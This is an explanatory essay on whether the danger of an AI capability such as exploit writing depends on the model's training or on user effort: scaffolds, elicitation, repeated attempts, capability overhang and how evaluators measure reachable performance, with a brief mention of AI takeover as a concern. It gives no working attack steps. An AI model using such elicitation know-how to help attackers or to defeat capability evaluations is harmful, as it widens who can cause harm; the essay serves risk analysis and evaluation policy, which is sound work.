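# Does the danger of an AI capability depend on how the model was trained or on the effort a user must spend to get it?

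## Two routes to the same capability

An AI model's capability at a task is what people can make it do with stated tools, prompts and spending. Capability can rise by two routes: the developer can train the model better, or users can build tools around it, refine their prompts and let it try the task many times. Researchers and governments concerned about AI misuse, such as in cyberattacks, disagree about whether the danger depends on the route. The question is hardest when a better-trained model does something dangerous that a patient user could already have got an older model to do.

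One such task is turning a known flaw in server software into an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an older model completes this task 5% of the time as released. An expert then spends two weeks building software around the model, which raises its success rate to 40%. Later, a developer releases a new model that succeeds 40% of the time from a one-line request. Is the new model more dangerous, and in whose hands?

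The new model changes little for the expert, at least on this task, because the expert already had 40%. Someone who cannot program goes from 5% to 40% on the day of the release. A criminal gang with money but no expert saves the cost of hiring one for two weeks. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than with the best alternative they already have. Test results also depend on which alternative the new model is compared with. It would score eight times as high as the old model in a test without the expert's software, but the same if the old model were given that software.

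### Who pays for what

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no training yet to follow instructions or to act as an agent (a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps). The developer pays for pre-training once, and the resources for building a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

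Post-training changes the weights again. The developer trains the base model on worked examples, on people's ratings of its answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check rewards the model when its code runs or its mathematics is correct. This stage has traditionally taken far less computation than pre-training, but a great deal of labour. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates that post-training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, took about 0.3% as much computation as pre-training it. As with pre-training, the developer pays for this stage once, and everyone who later uses the model benefits without any effort of their own.

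A model's capabilities can also improve without a change in its product name. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) retested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview using a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Scaffolding is software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow (the rules for what happens next) without changing the weights. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models inside three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model repeatedly reasons, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. The second prompts the model to play three roles: a planner that splits up the task, an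 actor that does the pieces, and a rater that reviews the work and can send it back. The third has the model write a plan without tools, then carry it out under a fresh prompt. Changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, though the scaffolds also differed somewhat in their tools.

Building a scaffold mainly takes skilled time. According to Starace, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one of its studies, so the expert's two weeks in the example are plausible. But developers also write scaffolds and sell products with them built in, and users of those products get the scaffold with as little effort as they get the training.

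Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can reach, using any combination of prompts, tools and further training. Evaluators do it before they trust a low score, and attackers do it because they want the result. METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators separate "spurious" failures, which a small fix removes, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A failure is spurious if a bug cuts off the task instructions, or if the model habitually submits answers unchecked with plenty of budget left. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure. METR calls this scheme informed guesswork, and the boundary is surely blurry, but the distinction helps with the opening case. If most of the older model's failures were spurious, the expert spent two weeks on repairs that a developer could have made once, in post-training, for all users. If they were real, the expert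 had to find a way around a limit in the model, and the next user might not find it.

Inference compute is the computing spent on running a model rather than training it. It allows longer chains of reasoning, more steps with tools, and more attempts. Each use adds to the cost, which the user pays directly or through a subscription. The amounts vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens (fragments of words, the unit in which models read and write) for a single run at a task. A common budget on one of their tests is 64,000 tokens.

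Extra attempts are the simplest way to spend it. Researchers write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k. If every attempt by the older model were an independent 5% chance, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

which is the same 40% as the expert's scaffold and the new model. That sum flatters the method. Ten attempts may all fail for one shared reason, and a success among the ten is worth little to a user who cannot tell which one it is.

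The two routes have also become harder to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and larger training runs. Users can also buy extra computing at the time of use, and if a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and fine-tune it. The report describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model.

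### Effort spent once and effort spent every time

User effort is the skill, time, money and computing a user must spend to reach a given performance. These are only partly interchangeable. Money easily buys computing, and it can hire skilled people, though they may refuse to help attack a hospital. A user with enough time can slowly gain skill. A teenager and an intelligence agency might both reach the 40%, but the teenager would mostly spend time and the agency would mostly spend money.

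It also matters a good deal when the effort must be made. Davidson and colleagues collected results on post-training enhancements, their term for any improvement made after a model's initial training, whether by tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers or fine-tuning. The term covers the developer's own post-training as well as everything users do. To compare enhancements, they used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with compute C performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

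Davidson and colleagues estimated similar gains for two methods that differ greatly in how much extra compute each use takes. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat a model with 20 times its training compute on some tests. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training compute, and they estimated that each use afterwards took no extra compute. The other method added a verifier for mathematics problems, a second model that rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best. This improved performance as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but every problem then took some 200 times the usual inference compute. These are rough figures from 2023, based on other people's published results for models that are now old, and Davidson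 and colleagues warn that any single estimate could be well off. However, the difference in when the extra compute is needed doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Whether effort is one-off or per-use determines how well an attack scales. Suppose the expert's two weeks come to 80 hours of work. Spread across a hundred similar targets, that is 48 minutes each. A method that needs 200 times the computing needs it for every target. One-off effort is therefore the greater obstacle for someone who wants to attack once, while per-use effort matters more to someone attacking in bulk. Scaffolds often add per-use effort to the one-off work of building them, since they call the model many times. One agent scaffold in the 2023 survey used about 80 times the computing of a direct request. This isn't always so. In Starace's experiment, the cheapest combination of model and scaffold was one that planned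 first and executed afterwards, and it was also the most accurate on the harder tasks.

Other people can also copy the result of one-off effort. Starace did not have to write a basic agent from scratch, because AISI publishes Inspect AI, an open-source testing framework whose companion package includes a working ReAct scaffold for the same tasks used in the study. Starace has in turn put the study's code online. If the expert in the opening example does the same, the next user can download the result instead of spending two weeks producing it. That user still needs enough skill to install it and still has to pay for computing, but avoids the largest part of the effort. A published scaffold resembles a training run in this respect, because work done once spares later users from repeating it.

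A scaffold does not always spare later users all the effort of developing their own. On the harder tasks, Starace's three-role scaffold beat ReAct with Anthropic's models but not with Google's or OpenAI's, so a scaffold that an expert has tuned to one model may need more work to suit another. Scaffolds also spare other users no effort if their builders keep them private.

### Reachable, and reachable by many

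Arguments about dangerous capabilities tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether any feasible combination of tools, prompts and attempts gets the model to a given level of performance, and the second is how many people could assemble that combination. "The old model could already do it" answers the first question, while "Now anyone can do it" answers the second. Both statements can be true of the same release, and both are roughly true in the opening case. The expert's 40% showed that the old model could reach that level, and the new model made it available to people who would never have built the scaffold.

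The evidence for each is also different. A single demonstration shows that a capability is reachable, but failed attempts can't quite rule it out, however many there are, because, as METR points out, it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. The number of people who can reach it has to be counted, and it changes whenever somebody publishes a scaffold or the price of computing falls.

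McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, draw nearly the same line when they recommend plotting a model's score against its inference compute instead of reporting one number. The high-compute end of the curve indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low-compute end indicates what everybody else could get. They also split the gains between generations of models into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs), efficiency (how few tokens a solution takes) and reliability (how often a run succeeds on the tasks within reach). Reach bears on what well-resourced actors could achieve, while efficiency and reliability bear mostly on how many people can afford the result. Newer models gained more consistently in reach and reliability than in efficiency. These gains don't show that training made the newly solved tasks possible for the first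 time, because every model in the main experiment ran inside one deliberately simple scaffold. An expert with two weeks to spare might have got more out of the older models.

How many people can act depends on the resources they already have as well as on what they do with the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures every actor on a partly built ladder, with rungs such as expertise, money, materials and access. AI adds some of the missing rungs. On this account, a capability becomes significantly dangerous when it expands who can achieve the harm, or when it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the attempt. There are some rungs AI cannot add by either route. A model may explain uranium enrichment to a beginner, but neither the model nor a better scaffold supplies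 centrifuges.

Some people hold that better training changes the risk even when users could have reproduced the gain themselves, because very few would have and because training may produce capabilities that no scaffold can. Others hold that the risk depends on how much effort a user must spend, so a training gain adds little danger if the people likely to do harm could and would have got the same result from an older model.

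Evaluators have a third answer. They supply the effort themselves and measure what a determined attacker could reach. METR's guidelines aim to measure the performance accessible with plausible amounts of further enhancement. OpenAI's safety framework ties the resources for elicitation to those of the actors OpenAI is worried about, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In a companion report, METR (2024) also recommends a safety margin between the measured performance and the danger threshold, to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders who have stolen the weights. This approach is designed to measure what can be reached, and is much less informative about how many people can reach it. Unless the new model in the opening case also improves inside the expert's scaffold, both models score 40% on such a test, and the result does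 not show the beginner's jump from 5%.

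## The case that better training changes the risk

Someone can accept that an expert could already get 40% from the older model and still think the new model is more dangerous, because it lets a beginner go from 5% to 40% without any work. Four arguments support this view. Better training removes effort for every user at once, removes the need for expertise, makes long tasks far more likely to succeed, and gives anyone who later builds a scaffold a better model to start from.

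### Less effort and less skill

A developer trains a model once for all its users, so the hours saved add up quickly. Suppose a thousand people want to attack a server, and each would need 80 hours to build a scaffold around the older model but no scaffold for the new one. The new model would save them 80,000 hours in total, or about 40 years for one person working full time. With the older model, most would never start, and many of those who did would give up.

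Users get an improvement from training even if they never looked for it, whereas a published scaffold saves work only for those who hear about it and can keep it running.

Expertise is often a harder barrier than time or money. A criminal who needs a security expert has to find one, persuade them to break the law and trust them to keep quiet, which could take months and might fail. Besides writing the scaffold, the expert has to judge which of the model's outputs are worth pursuing and work out why a run failed. If training teaches the model to test and correct its own exploits, the user no longer has to supply that judgement. A recent and disputed example is non-experts' use of Claude Mythos Preview to produce exploits.

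This argument applies to tasks where know-how is what holds people back. It has much less force where the missing ingredient is a centrifuge.

### Reliability over many steps

An attack on a computer network usually takes many steps, such as finding a flaw, writing the exploit, getting in and moving on to other machines. Suppose a task has n steps, the model succeeds at each one with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. For 20 steps,

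0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

An improvement of nine percentage points per step therefore turns a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The longer the task, the greater the difference:

| Steps in the task | Completed at 90% per step | Completed at 99% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 117 |

A test of single steps would show only the rise from 90% to 99%, which could easily make the new model look like a minor update. The gain matters most to beginners, because an expert watching the run can spot and repair a failed step, and so relies less on the model getting everything right unaided.

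The formula is too harsh on the weaker model, though, because a scaffold can catch errors. Suppose the scaffold checks every step, notices every failure and allows one more try, and that the second try is independent of the first. The chance of getting through a step becomes

1 − 0.10² = 0.99,

and the weaker model now completes the 20-step task 82% of the time as well. It makes only about 10% more attempts per step, plus whatever the checks cost. Under these assumptions, a fairly simple scaffold reproduces the entire training gain.

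So the compounding argument favours training only where checking and retrying don't work. Some errors go unnoticed until much later, and some steps allow only one try because a failed exploit may crash the server or set off an alarm. The argument is much weaker for work that an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, where they can fail as often as their budget allows.

### A better model to build on

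A fair comparison gives both models the same help. People who say "You could have done this with the old model" are comparing the new model as released with the old model plus two weeks of expert work, which makes the new model look unremarkable. But the expert can put the new model into the same scaffold. If it scores 70% there, the best available performance has risen from the old model's 40% to 70%, and the scaffold has made the new model more dangerous than it was as released.

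The gains from training and scaffolding may also overlap. If the older model often submitted exploits without testing them, and the scaffold forced it to test them, then training the next model to test its own work fixes a problem the scaffold had already fixed. The new model might still score about 40% inside the scaffold. No general rule predicts how far the gains add up, so METR's attempt to compare post-training with scaffolding matters to both sides. The argument from a better starting point is strongest when training fixes failures that the scaffold did not.

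### How much prompting recovered from InstructGPT's training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment that compared training with user effort. The researchers started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (or weights). They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they adjusted the first model with reinforcement learning so that its answers scored well with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it produced InstructGPT. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, a tiny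 fraction of the data used in pre-training.

The contractors then compared different models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which includes a few worked examples, to help it follow instructions, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time, give or take 4 points.

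If the two models had been equally good, the rate would have been 50%, so InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 was 35 points. The few-shot prompt removed 14 of them, or 40%. Odds are arguably a better scale, since preference rates bunch up as they approach 100%. The odds in InstructGPT's favour were about 5.7 to 1 against plain GPT-3 and 2.4 to 1 against prompted GPT-3. The prompt therefore cut the odds by a factor of 2.3, and another cut by a factor of 2.4 would have made them even. On either scale, prompting achieved roughly half of the improvement these judges saw from training.

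Both sides can use this result. Writing a prompt takes far less work than the expert's two weeks in the opening example, so half is probably closer to the minimum that user effort could recover than to the maximum. But the prompt still left a clear gap, and users had to know to write it. A general prompt about following instructions is easy to copy. For a specialised task, the worked examples in the prompt have to be correct, and someone who can't program can't write correct examples of an exploit.

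Ouyang and colleagues also tried the models informally on tasks that were very rare in the fine-tuning data, such as summarising code and answering questions about it. InstructGPT could follow instructions for these tasks. GPT-3 could do the tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting and usually didn't follow the instructions as given. This is close to the pattern in the opening case.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text. This matters to beginners, who often wouldn't notice inventions that an expert might catch.

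The experiment is weak evidence about dangerous tasks because it measured which answers people preferred, and an exploit can be slightly better than another and still not work. Nearly half the prompts in one of the training sets asked for generated text, such as a short story. Most of the prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so they tended to be phrased as instructions, which probably favoured the model trained on instructions. The training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, although the researchers found a way to reduce the losses.

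Other experiments suggest that the gain from instruction training varied widely between tasks. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested whether a model could infer a task's instruction from a few examples and write it down. The largest instruction-trained model reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while the original GPT-3 was far below human performance throughout. Both models were given examples, so examples in the prompt did not make up for the missing training here. Among the smaller models, however, instruction training brought no significant advantage. One improvement can thus depend on another, since post-training clearly helped only a large model that was already capable from pre-training. This fits the argument from a better starting point, though the experiment didn't involve scaffolds.

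*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%, a difference small enough to be noise. On this task, someone with access to the older model had nothing to gain from the newer one.

### The 2023 argument over human feedback

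OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that also used RLHF, on 30 November 2022. Early the next year, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about whether RLHF research had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, and ChatGPT's success was central to their argument. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs an online forum on AI safety. Although they weren't arguing about misuse, much of the argument concerned how much it matters that a model is easy to use.

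Christiano held that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy good examples, worked nearly as well, and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He also thought that RLHF did not appear to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, but that it affected risk indirectly by making systems more useful.

Habryka found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in additional AI investment. He later cited an estimate by UBS analysts that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

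Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable. Once Habryka explained that he was measuring it against total AI investment of $200–500 billion, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. They still disagreed about the cause. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model with supervised training (learning from selected examples) and one with RLHF, and they suggested real but modest differences. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decision to train ChatGPT as a conversational assistant for ordinary users, to how easily people could access it, and to how little the public had known about earlier progress. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

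Habryka replied that good conversations for supervised training would have been much harder to produce, and that this method would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said. He cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF and which he considered far less viable as a product. But his belief about the training was based on someone else's guess, and he accepted that poor training data was a plausible explanation for Sydney's shortcomings.

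OpenAI's own staff largely support Christiano on capability. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman says that ChatGPT's raw capabilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, also of OpenAI, says the same basic models had been on sale to developers for almost a year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the earlier models were fundamentally the same technology, with RLHF as perhaps a small difference. But ChatGPT's developers also told MIT Technology Review that adding conversational data to the training had a big positive effect, so the change went beyond the interface.

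If Christiano is right, a developer could have replaced RLHF with supervised training at little loss. The developer would still have trained the model, so his claim does not show that users could have replaced that training with their own effort. It counts against crediting RLHF in particular, but it does little to weaken the view that better training changes the risk.

Habryka's evidence shows that a capability already on the market can have a far greater effect once it becomes easy to use. We can't tell from it how much of ChatGPT's effect came from training, because the chat interface and free access arrived at the same time. Roose (2023) reports in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* that OpenAI gave its staff only two weeks to release the chatbot.

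It is also telling that no outside developer built such a chatbot before OpenAI did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he had expected one to do so during the roughly ten months the model was available. A good product needed comparatively little further work, yet users didn't do it. OpenAI may have been partly responsible, since critics pointed out that its rules had long barred many of the more interesting chatbots.

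Christiano also saw a risk in responding to this view by holding back on training. If developers don't train models to be useful, people will underestimate what the models can do, and the change will be more abrupt when someone eventually draws the capability out. A model that looks harmless only because it is awkward to use may become dangerous quickly once someone publishes a single scaffold.

### When the saving is small

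The main objection to the view is that many training gains save only a little effort, and a small saving may not bring in anyone new. Suppose a release cuts the work of building the exploit scaffold from 80 hours to 70. There may be nobody who would spend 70 hours attacking a hospital but not 80. Experts would carry on as before, and beginners still couldn't do it. How often this happens depends on how many actors there are at each level of effort, and the opposing view relies heavily on that count.

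The objection is correct about cases like that one, but hours are a poor measure of the barrier. If the 10 hours saved were the ones that required an expert programmer, a beginner may now be able to finish the task by doing the remaining 70.

Harm can also grow without any new attackers. If a release reduces the work per target from 80 minutes to 70, a gang that works the same hours can attack about 14% more targets. This holds only for effort repeated for each target, not for the one-off work of building a scaffold.

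Small savings also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases reduces the required effort by 10%, the 80 hours become

80 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 28 hours.

If ten successive releases together cut the time an attack takes from two weeks to less than one, many more people might attempt it. A reviewer who compared each release only with the one before could still dismiss all ten as minor. Comparing new models with a fixed baseline as well as with their immediate predecessors would avoid this mistake.

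It is also hard to predict how many people a gain in convenience will attract. Before ChatGPT's release, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. ChatGPT's users are only loosely comparable to attackers, because trying a free chatbot is quick and legal. Someone determined to attack a hospital is presumably less sensitive to convenience than someone who is merely curious.

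These replies don't show that every training gain raises the risk. If a new model only saves a few hours for people who already had the skill to carry out an attack, and who meant to do it once, the risk changes very little. Anyone who says a particular release is more dangerous has to identify the barrier its training removed and the people that barrier had stopped.

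## The case that user effort decides the risk

On the opposing view, every dangerous result takes some user effort, and better training matters only if it reduces that effort enough for someone to succeed who couldn't before. The security company AISLE has made a related claim, that the system around a model matters more than the model itself.

### Training as a price cut

Let C₀ be the least effort a user needs to get a result, such as a working exploit, without the new training, and let C₁ be the least effort with it. C₀ covers every other route, including an older model in a scaffold, repeated attempts, and doing the work without AI. A person's means are the most effort they can and would spend on the result. Those with means of at least C₀ could already get it, and those with means below C₁ still can't. The training therefore makes a difference only to people whose means lie between the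 two. If N(c) is the number of people with harmful intent whose means are at least c, the training adds

N(C₁) − N(C₀)

attackers.

Holders of this view can still call a release dangerous. If nobody could get the result by any other route, C₀ (the effort needed without the release) is infinite, and everyone who can manage C₁ (the effort needed with it) is a new attacker. But when C₀ was already low, they don't accept that a higher score means a higher risk.

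In an invented population of 10,000 people who want to attack a server, 9,000 can spend a day on it, 900 can spend a week and 100 can spend a month. The number of new attackers then depends on where the price starts and where it ends:

| Effort before the release | Effort after it | Able before | Able after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | Two weeks | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Three weeks | Three days | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
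| Three days | One day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Three weeks | An afternoon | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| An afternoon | A minute | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

In the first row, the experts save a week, but nobody else gains access to the capability. The time saved is a poor predictor of how many people gain access, since a cut of eighteen days adds 900 people and a further cut of two days adds 9,000. The last row applies if someone has already published a scaffold that takes an afternoon to set up. The new model might do far better than the old one when both are tested as released, but it would give nobody new access, because everyone in this population could already spare an afternoon to set up the scaffold.

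The count depends on the order of events, though. In the last row, the scaffold's publisher gave access to the 9,900 people. If the developer had released the new model first, the scaffold would have added nobody. A scaffold also adds nobody until someone writes and shares it. "Users could already do this" means with three weeks of work if each user has to build the scaffold, and with an afternoon's work only once they can download it. People who use the argument to defend a release need to say how much effort they mean.

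The zero in the first row also depends on the example's assumption that nobody has between one week and one month to spend. Real people's available time isn't limited to three values. If the numbers fall smoothly from 1,000 people at one week to 100 at one month (along a straight line when both scales are logarithmic), about 335 people can spend two weeks and about 175 can spend three. The same cut from three weeks to two then nearly doubles the number of attackers. Showing that a small saving adds nobody would therefore require measuring how much time attackers can actually spend and finding a gap in those amounts.

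An estimate of user effort also has to cover the whole attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for the phases of an attack where better AI would most change how attackers carry it out and how far they can scale it. It uses records of real breaches from the security firm Mandiant and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase in historical attacks. This is close to measuring C₀ phase by phase.

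Such a breakdown can change the decision on whether to release a model. Suppose the three-week attack takes one day to find a target, fifteen to write the exploit and five to move through the network unnoticed. A model that halves the first phase saves only half a day. One that writes the exploit instantly cuts the attack to six days, which puts it within reach of the 900 people who have a week, but not the 9,000 who have only a day. Someone who saw only the second model's perfect score at writing exploits would probably think it much more dangerous than that.

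### What a count of attackers leaves out

The model counts the people who can attack, but risk also depends on what each of them does. In the first row of the table, the release adds no attackers, but if the full effort must be repeated for each target, the 100 people with a month to spend can now attack two targets each instead of one.

The model also leaves out the chance that a user's effort fails. If three weeks of work gives a 40% chance of success with the old AI model and an 80% chance with the new one, the effort is the same, but the 100 attackers can expect 80 successes instead of 40. One repair is to measure the effort needed to get a result with a given reliability, such as "an exploit that works four times in five". But users may need far more effort to reach that reliability with the old AI model, or may never reach it, and then it's no longer true that they could have got the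 same result anyway.

Long projects give other people more time to notice them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and suspend accounts. If each day of work carries a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the other days, an attacker gets through three weeks undiscovered with probability

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34,

and through two weeks with probability

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

Reducing the effort required can therefore increase the share of attackers who finish, even if it attracts no new ones. This effect largely disappears when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, because the developer can't see what they do.

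Attackers also differ in how much harm they do, so a large count can be misleading. Suppose each of the 100 people with a month to spend would do 500 times as much damage as each of the 9,000 with a day. Together the 100 would do 50,000 units of harm and the 9,000 would do 9,000. Making the 100 just 20% more destructive would add 10,000 units, more than giving all 9,000 access would add. But the number of attackers can matter more if a single success by anyone would be catastrophic.

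Finally, the 10,000 is itself an assumption. An easy tool may create intent in people who would never have considered a three-week project.

A fuller version of the model would multiply each potential attacker's number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds undiscovered and by the harm from a success, then add up the results. User effort still affects most of these factors. People attempt an attack more often when it takes less effort, and a shorter attack is harder to notice. I think the view still holds in this form, but it loses its most convenient conclusion, because a release may add risk even if it brings in no new attackers.

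### Christiano's argument for sharing information

C₀ can fall long after a developer finishes training a model, whenever someone finds a better way to use it. People in AI safety call an accumulation of unused improvements an overhang. They worry that someone will apply all of them at once, so that capabilities jump with little warning.

Later in 2023, Christiano extended his worry about holding back RLHF to scaffolding. He argued that sharing information about what language model agents can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it also speeds up AI development. He meant test tasks, results and accounts of agents' strengths and weaknesses, along with small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, which he had helped start and which later became METR, but he spoke only for himself. His main concern was AI takeover,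 in which AI systems escape human control, rather than misuse.

Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. Part of the argument was that if they invested only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small additional investment could later produce a large jump in performance. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements while models were still fairly weak.

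Christiano put rough numbers on this. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be gone. He also guessed that an extra day for technical work on risk would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. If r is the fraction of a day recovered later and v is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net effect in present days is

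rv − 1 = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

On these figures the trade breaks even. But he was open to values of r anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and with v still at 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He thought later days might be worth even more for policy, which would favour working on agents early.

The larger claim was that sharing information on capabilities helps people understand what models can do. Developers who underestimate their models may protect them too weakly against theft, and governments respond to dangers they can see. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5–10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He also thought that secrecy wouldn't delay the main ideas for long. People independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, several times within two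 months of GPT-3's release.

Christiano thought his case would become stronger if existing models could already transform the world given the right agent design, because the most important task would then be to notice this and slow the training of better models. His argument here agrees with the view that user effort decides the risk, because if the time needed for a dangerous use could suddenly fall from three weeks to an afternoon, it's better to find that out early.

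His calculations don't apply to misuse, however, because they measure the harm of sharing in days of faster progress, whereas the harm from misuse should be measured by how many people gain an ability. In the invented population, publishing the afternoon's scaffold would immediately give 9,900 people the ability to attack. Publishing only the fact that such a scaffold works, without its code, would reduce the effort needed by much less, though attackers would learn that the search is worthwhile. ARC Evals did roughly this in 2023, when it reported how many agents completed each task but left out transcripts and details of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

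### One jump or many

The overhang argument works best if scaffolding offers a fixed supply of gains that people can use up. Some critics think new gains will keep appearing. Many scaffolds that fail with a weak model work with a stronger one, so each new model may make new improvements possible. Publishing today's best scaffold would then make attacks easier now without preventing the next jump. One critic called the idea of "burning up" the overhang naive for this reason.

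A defender of work on scaffolding agreed that there would be a series of gains, but expected the research to bring diminishing returns. If the easiest gains come first, early work can make a later jump smaller even if it can't prevent one. How much smaller depends on how many of the gains carry over from one model to the next, which nobody in these exchanges had measured.

The overhang argument has little historical support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. To explore what would happen if a government banned AI progress while computer chips kept improving, the researcher looked for technologies that outside events had held back while a key component got better. Rapid catching up after such a pause would be a precedent for overhang.

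The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during and after the Second World War, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend. AI Impacts found no other case of an outside interruption followed by faster growth.

In the case of scaffolding, the model corresponds to the engine and the scaffold to the car. The comparison is loose. AI Impacts suggests that examples are lacking partly because governments rarely lift bans completely and investors lose interest during them, but nobody has banned scaffolding. More usefully, AI Impacts also observes that few people had much to gain from the land speed record, and that someone might have built a jet-powered car sooner if more had been at stake.

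Companies can earn a lot from coding agents, so they are unlikely to leave large, easy gains in coding unused for long. Tasks with no legal market, such as making a biological weapon, attract much less open development. An overhang is therefore more plausible for some of the most dangerous tasks than for the profitable ones. Cyberattacks are a mixed case because they draw on the same programming skills that companies are paying to improve.

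In an online debate after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, AI safety researchers disagreed about how much untapped capability existing models had. One side argued that companies were racing to train new models before they had properly explored the old ones, so tests might detect a dangerous capability long after users could have elicited it. A participant on the other side thought reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily accessible capability, and that the untapped amount had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. But this participant also found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful with biological weapons, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any later fall in C₀ is permanent.

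### When testing lowers the price

Measuring how far C₀ could fall can itself lower it. In the same 2025 debate, a critic of public agent testing, including METR's, argued that evaluators either build weak scaffolds, which miss capabilities and give people false confidence, or build strong ones in public and so do the improvement work themselves.

The dilemma is less severe if evaluators can publish results without their methods, but some results are useful only if others can check them, and checking requires the scaffold. One reader of Christiano's argument also worried that published scores might lead developers to compete for the best score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and suggested that evaluators publish only the highest score on each task, without naming the model.

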